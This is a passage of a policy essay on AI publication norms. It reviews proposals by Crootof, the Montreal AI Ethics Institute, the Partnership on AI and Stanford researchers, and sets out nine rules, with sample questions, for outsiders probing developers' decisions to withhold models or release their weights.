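A developer might overstate a danger to justify secrecy that serves its own interests. The law professor Rebecca Crootof called this "the pretext problem" in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), which the online journal *Lawfare* published less than two weeks before OpenAI released the full GPT-2. She pointed out that a developer can keep a system secret and still describe what it does and why nobody else may have it, so that others can judge whether the danger is credible, given the commercial value of the secret. She argued that outsiders should publicly criticise reasons that "don't pass the laugh test", which would gradually make publication norms more precise.

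Testing a developer's reason by whether outsiders would laugh at it works only when they have enough facts, because they can also laugh at a sound reason. Many people dismissed Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview as publicity weeks before security firms confirmed that most of the flaws they had checked were real.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) similarly warns that people with a stake in a model could use restricted release to suppress information about its risks without having to answer for censorship. The institute wanted publishers to keep a public list of the papers they had rejected, with reasons, and to let authors appeal if they suspected discrimination. This would expose weak excuses, but if a paper really was dangerous, listing it would also reveal that the idea existed.

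The institute also suggested stricter review for riskier papers. Each reviewer would rate the likelihood of each risk from 0 to 5, multiply the rating by a weight for how dangerous the consequences would be, and add up the results. The publisher would then compare the average of the reviewers' totals with a threshold. If the threshold is 20 and three reviewers' totals are 8, 8 and 32, the average is 16 and the paper passes, even if the third reviewer is the only one who knows anything about biological weapons. Someone questioning a developer that uses such a system should therefore ask how far apart the reviewers' totals were, as well as whether the model passed.

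### Proposals for reviewing releases

The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made two recommendations to each of three groups. Individual researchers should report more about their work, including the computing power they used (which indicates who else could build the same thing), and regularly discuss its possible consequences. Research leaders should review those consequences early and praise staff who point out dangers. Conferences and journals should judge how well a paper deals with its consequences and have a separate panel decide whether it is too risky to publish in full.

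The Partnership on AI kept the last two tasks apart because they require different expertise. It also warned against judging a paper only by the risks its authors had identified, since authors who expect to be punished for admitting a risk will be tempted to hide it. Developers will be tempted in the same way if journalists turn every risk a developer admits into a headline about recklessness. The partnership also conceded that a real concern about harm is hard to distinguish from an effort to protect intellectual property.

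A year later, Liang, Bommasani and two colleagues at Stanford University proposed a review board in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*. They thought it was a problem that each developer set its own release policy, because a single unsafe release could harm everyone. Under their plan, a developer would announce which models it was willing to share. A researcher who wanted access would send the board a two- or three-page proposal, and at least three board members, including one from the developer, would assess it. The board would then advise the developer, which would make the decision. If the developer overruled the board, the wider community would know.

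Liang and colleagues limited the plan to access for outside researchers, so the board could not have stopped a product launch or a general release. It could only have embarrassed a developer that rejected its advice. The plan did not require the developer to give its reasons, but outsiders would at least have known to ask for them.

The board does not seem to have been set up. Stanford HAI, which houses the centre behind the proposal, describes the centre's Foundation Model Transparency Index as one way to shape community norms. The index compares what companies disclose, but it doesn't help researchers get access to models. Four years after the proposal, Anthropic itself chose who could use Mythos Preview, and Schneier and Lie were still asking for academics to be included.

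The Partnership on AI's recommendations had limited success too. Do and Pang (2023) found that researchers generally thought it important to consider unintended consequences but rarely did so, mainly because they had no formal process for it and academia rewards fast publication. The partnership advertised for a *Publication Norms Research Fellow* to study why responsible publication was hard to adopt. The advice to stage releases has lasted better. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) tells developers to offer a model in a closed or controlled form first, and to publish the weights only if no substantial harm has emerged after a sufficient time.

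The Montreal institute's public list of rejected papers has not become normal practice. California's SB 53 now partly addresses pretexts by prohibiting misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not cover a company that exaggerates a smaller danger.

Later proposals have also mostly addressed developers. In 2023, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues recommended in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that laboratories set up review boards of their own safety and security staff and complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before each release. An exception is *‘Have You Thought About . . .’*, a short essay in Communications of the ACM by the computer scientist Amy Bruckman about how to tell other researchers that their work may do harm. Bruckman advises critics to speak to the researcher privately first, ask politely and remember that the researcher may already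 have considered the problem at length.

### What researchers thought of review

AI researchers were more open to review before publication than the hostile reaction to GPT-2 might suggest. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Twenty per cent strongly agreed, and 39 per cent somewhat agreed, that research institutions should seriously discuss the ethics of publishing work that might do harm.

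Zhang and colleagues also asked how openly researchers should share different parts of their work. Of those asked about a general description of the methods, 84 per cent said it must always be shared, but only 22 per cent of those asked about the trained model said the same. Most respondents would therefore have accepted some exceptions for the model, though perhaps only rare ones, since the next option on the scale was that researchers "need a very strong reason not to share". The habit of mocking anyone who held back, which Leahy described, may have depended on a vocal minority.

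Only 17 per cent of the 3,030 people contacted completed any of the survey, and they were more likely than the others to work at universities. People who knew about AI safety or gave it high priority were more likely to support review. The answers are seven years old. The question was about discussions inside an institution, so supporters of review might object to questions from a senator or a rival company.

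### Nine rules for questioners

The existing proposals contain some rules that questioners could adopt directly or adapt. Others follow from evidence about how developers have responded to scrutiny.

| Rule | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for reasons for release as well as for withholding | Proposed, as questions for researchers to ask themselves | Partnership on AI |
| Say beforehand what answer would suffice | Inference | Suspicions that fitted whatever a company did |
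| Ask early, and about process | Inference; early review is a proposal for research leaders | Accountability experiments; Partnership on AI |
| Judge the evidence separately from the motive | Inference | Tests of Mythos Preview, which were useful whatever Anthropic's motives were |
| Hold rivals to one standard | Inference | Charges of hypocrisy aimed at a single company |
| Let a developer change its mind if it says what changed | Proposed in part; the condition is an inference | Bruckman, on letting people save face |
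| Accept confidential checking where publication is dangerous | Proposed | Partnership on AI |
| Declare one's own interests | Inference | Questioners who gain from a particular answer |
| Press harder where harm is irreversible | Proposed in part, as stricter review of riskier papers | Montreal AI Ethics Institute |

**Reasons on both sides.** A guide on the Partnership on AI's website includes an exercise in which researchers imagine regretting, a year later, that they published their work, and then regretting that they did not. Outsiders can ask a developer about both kinds of regret. Someone who asks only about the dangers of a release, or only about its benefits, assumes that one of the two choices needs no defence. Bruckman opposed face recognition for years until a blind student explained how much it would help to know who was in the room. Bruckman still would not work on it, but now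 knew that this choice would deprive some people of that help.

Whittlestone and Ovadya trace most disagreements about openness to beliefs about the risks, about whether restriction would work, and about whether future systems will require habits of restraint. Testing a model can change someone's mind about its risks, and a successful copy of a withheld model can change their mind about whether withholding works. Neither is likely to persuade someone who wants restraint now to build the habit for future systems. That person should say so at the start rather than keep requesting tests whose results couldn't satisfy them.

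A developer that knows about a test in advance could adjust its model to pass it. The questioner should therefore name the kind of test and the result that would be convincing, and let an outside group choose the individual test items.

**Early questions about process.** Experiments on accountability suggest that people think most carefully if they expect, before committing themselves, to be questioned. Outsiders often learn that a model exists only when the developer announces its decision, so they have to ask about the process before they know of a particular model. They can ask who decides, who may object and which results would stop a launch. The answers also make it easier to notice when the developer later skips a step.

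**Evidence and motive.** A questioner who suspects that a company wants publicity can say so, but should still accept a good test result. The questioner also should not treat an admission of risk as a confession of bad faith. A company that volunteers an unfavourable result gives outsiders evidence they can use, whatever it hoped to gain.

The simplest way to treat rivals equally is to send the same written questions to every developer of a comparable model and publish the answers side by side, including any refusals to answer. Questioners should hold every developer's evidence to the same standard without expecting them all to make the same decision. One company may have good reason to publish its weights and another to withhold them, because their models can do different things.

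**Changes of mind.** Few companies invite correction as openly as Leahy did before deciding not to release a copy of GPT-2, but they can all prepare for it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends that developers write a memorandum for each release decision, stating the period it covers, who would gain access under each option, the evidence, and what would reopen the question. Possible triggers include new weights from abroad, a large fall in the cost of running models, and users removing the safeguards. A developer that had listed its triggers could justify reversing a decision by pointing to one that had occurred. If none had, outsiders could ask what else had changed its mind.

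**Confidential checking.** The Partnership on AI suggested a pool of experts to advise on difficult publication decisions under strict non-disclosure agreements, which were meant to stop work from leaking to competitors. Outsiders have less reason to accept secrecy for that purpose than for keeping an attack method from attackers. When they do accept it, they can still ask who chose the experts and whether the experts may say publicly that they disagree.

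**Declared interests.** The Partnership on AI thought that authors might disclose their funding and any changes their employer had made to a paper. Questioners could similarly state whether they work for a competitor, own shares or have already campaigned for one outcome. The drawback is that people in the experiments on accountability tended to shift towards the opinions of an audience whose views they knew, so a developer might tell a declared critic what the critic wants to hear. Questioners with opposed interests, such as a company that sells closed models and a charity that depends on open ones, could reduce this problem by signing the same question. An employee whose declaration would identify them could instead explain their interest to a journalist or an official.

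**Irreversible harm.** Wasil and colleagues want deeply uncertain developers to consider that they cannot undo publication. For the same reason, outsiders should ask their hardest questions about open weights before the release. But Crootof warns that people who always let irreversibility decide will also block useful technology. Delay can also do permanent harm, for instance to a patient who dies before researchers can use a withheld medical model. Outsiders should therefore press harder on whichever decision risks the larger permanent loss, which for open weights will often be the release.

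### A hostile question about a withheld model

Suppose a company announces that its new model is too dangerous to release because it finds serious software flaws. A reporter asks whether the company is saying this just to promote its share sale. The company would deny it whether or not it was true, so the reporter learns nothing from the denial unless a spokesperson lets something slip, which companies train them not to do.

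Under the rules, the reporter could write:

> You say this model finds flaws that public models miss. How many flaws did your model and the public models each find when given the same programs, tools and budget, and how many of the reports were false alarms? If you cannot publish the figures, who outside the company has checked them, and may they say whether they agree with you? What are hospitals and small firms losing while they wait? What would have to happen for you to release the model, and when will you next consider it? I will report that your reason is weak if reviewers you did not choose find that public models catch nearly all the same flaws, and that your warning has support if they find that public models miss most of them. I have sent the same questions to your competitors, and I own no shares in any of your companies.

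The reporter could learn something from each likely answer, including a refusal.

| Answer | What the reporter could infer |
|---|---|
| Public models find nearly all the same flaws | Withholding prevents little, so the company needs a better reason or has one it has not given |
| Public models miss most of them, and outside reviewers confirm it | The warning about the model's ability is sound, although withholding may still not be the best response |
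| The figures are secret, but the company names its reviewers | The next questions should go to the reviewers |
| The company names no condition for release and no date for reconsidering | The restriction may be permanent, even if the company calls it temporary |
| The company refuses to give figures or let anyone check them privately | Fear of helping attackers does not fully explain the refusal |

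The offer of confidential checking removes the most common excuse for refusing, so a refusal is more informative than it would have been to the hostile question. It still would not prove that the company was bluffing. The NSA has a role in reviewing unreleased models, so a government might have told the company to keep quiet.

The question about hospitals and small firms could also reveal whether the company had considered them at all. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends that evaluations estimate separately how much a restriction deters casual misusers and how much trouble it causes legitimate users. A company that has made only the first estimate has not examined how its decision affects the legitimate users.

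### A hostile question about an open-weight release

Suppose a different company is about to publish the weights of a model with extensive knowledge of biology. A campaigner asks how many people have to die before the company stops arming terrorists. The campaigner is assuming that the model would help terrorists, which is the point in dispute. The company can respond by talking about freedom and small businesses, without revealing whether it has done any testing.

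The campaigner could ask instead:

> Before you publish these weights, will you retrain the model as an attacker would, and let an outside group repeat the test? How does the retrained version compare with the best public weights, and with the best model available only through a hosted service? Which result would stop the release? What will the weights let people do that a hosted version would not? Which faults did outsiders find in your last model because they had its weights, and what did you change? I have campaigned against open weights for two years. If the outside group finds that your model adds nothing to what people can already download, I will not oppose this release.

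The two comparisons can lead to opposite impressions, as they do for OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. Zhang reports that in tests of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that other leading open models performed comparably. The release therefore added little to what those open models offered, but it also made nearly OpenAI's best performance on those tests available in a form that the company could not monitor or withdraw. A campaigner who asked only whether the model was safe might have heard about just one of these comparisons.

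Asking a developer which test result would stop a release shows whether the tests can affect the decision. If no result would stop it, the tests only describe the model. The developer might have good reasons to release the model anyway, but it could not then present the tests as a safeguard.

Asking about earlier faults tests the case for openness, which hostile questions usually ignore. In Stanford HAI's summary, Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, argued that openness makes developers hold themselves to a higher standard because outsiders examine their work. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that published weights allow inspection that closed models do not, but that this helps only if outsiders have the skills and coordination to act on what they find. A company can support Pineau's argument by listing faults that outsiders found and the repairs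 it made, but until it has such a list, it can only hope that outsiders will look.

The company might also reply that its licence forbids harmful uses. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that people allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes the licence prohibited, and concludes that legal terms offer little practical security once weights are public. So an answer that relies on the licence would suggest that the company has no better protection.

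These questions are too long for a press conference. A reporter with time for only one could ask the withholding company what would make it release the model, or the open-weight company what would have made it withhold its model. A description of the company's values would not properly answer either question.

### Objections

Powerful companies could use rules like these to avoid answering questions. A company that disliked a question could complain that the person asking had not declared an interest, had not said what justification would be enough, or should have accepted a private briefing. Bruckman's advice to speak privately first works best between colleagues of similar standing. A large company can ignore a private letter from a parents' group, and nobody else will know that the group wrote.

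The best reply is that the rules guide people who ask and set no conditions for getting an answer. A competitor with an undeclared interest may still have found a real fault, just as a hypocrite can make a correct criticism. Precise questions are also harder to evade than insults. This reply fails where asking a precise question takes expertise. People have to know what a false-alarm rate is before they can ask for one, and companies have far more experts than most of the people their models affect. The rules could therefore favour professional critics, some of whom need the companies' cooperation for their work. Scientific associations could draft questions for others to use. Respondents to the 2019 survey trusted such bodies more than almost anyone else to shape AI in the public interest, though someone would have to pay for the drafting.

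People also cannot realistically be expected to ignore a company's motives when it has hidden the facts. Someone who cannot examine a model has to decide how far to trust its developer, and whether the developer has a reason to lie is relevant. The rule allows both judgements but keeps them separate. A company's motives should affect how much people trust its word, but they have no bearing on a result that independent testers can reproduce. The separation is much less useful when no such result exists. In December 2026 the public had no independent test of the secret findings about cryptography, and nearly everyone who could officially describe them had a reason to be reassuring. One of the few useful things outsiders could do then was ask who wanted what and who was free to speak.

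Campaigners may argue that anger works. OpenAI restored GPT-4o about a day after users protested, and it seems unlikely that a polite questionnaire would have achieved that. Amodei has also welcomed harsh criticism of Anthropic. Bruckman warns that people who feel antagonised will "dig their heels in", but accepts that a critic who sincerely expects immediate harm may have to forget about politeness.

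None of the nine rules requires a calm tone, however. The users of GPT-4o were angry, but they asked for one specific thing, so OpenAI knew what would satisfy them. A furious campaigner can likewise name the test that a company should run. But attention tends to go to the angriest sentence. An editor short of space will probably print the sentence about terrorists and cut the offer to accept a good result. A campaign that makes such an offer may also lose supporters who oppose the release whatever the tests find. It is an open question whether developers answer an angry question less fully than a calm one with the same content. Researchers could test this by sending matched versions to many companies, although few companies build the most advanced models.

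Finally, nobody can enforce the rules. Crootof accepts that compliance with all norms is limited. Some of these rules would be worth following even if nobody else followed them. For example, a reporter can send the same questions to five companies and get a useful comparison without anyone's permission. Institutions can also bind themselves to some of the rules. A newspaper could require the experts it quotes to declare their interests, and a legislative committee could put the same written questions to developers that publish weights and developers that do not.

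The rules that most need enforcing are those that put the questioner at a disadvantage. A critic who declares an interest looks less credible than one who conceals it, and a competitor gains nothing by admitting that another company gave a good answer. A questioner who has promised to accept a test result can still raise a new objection once the result is known, and others can then only point to the promise.
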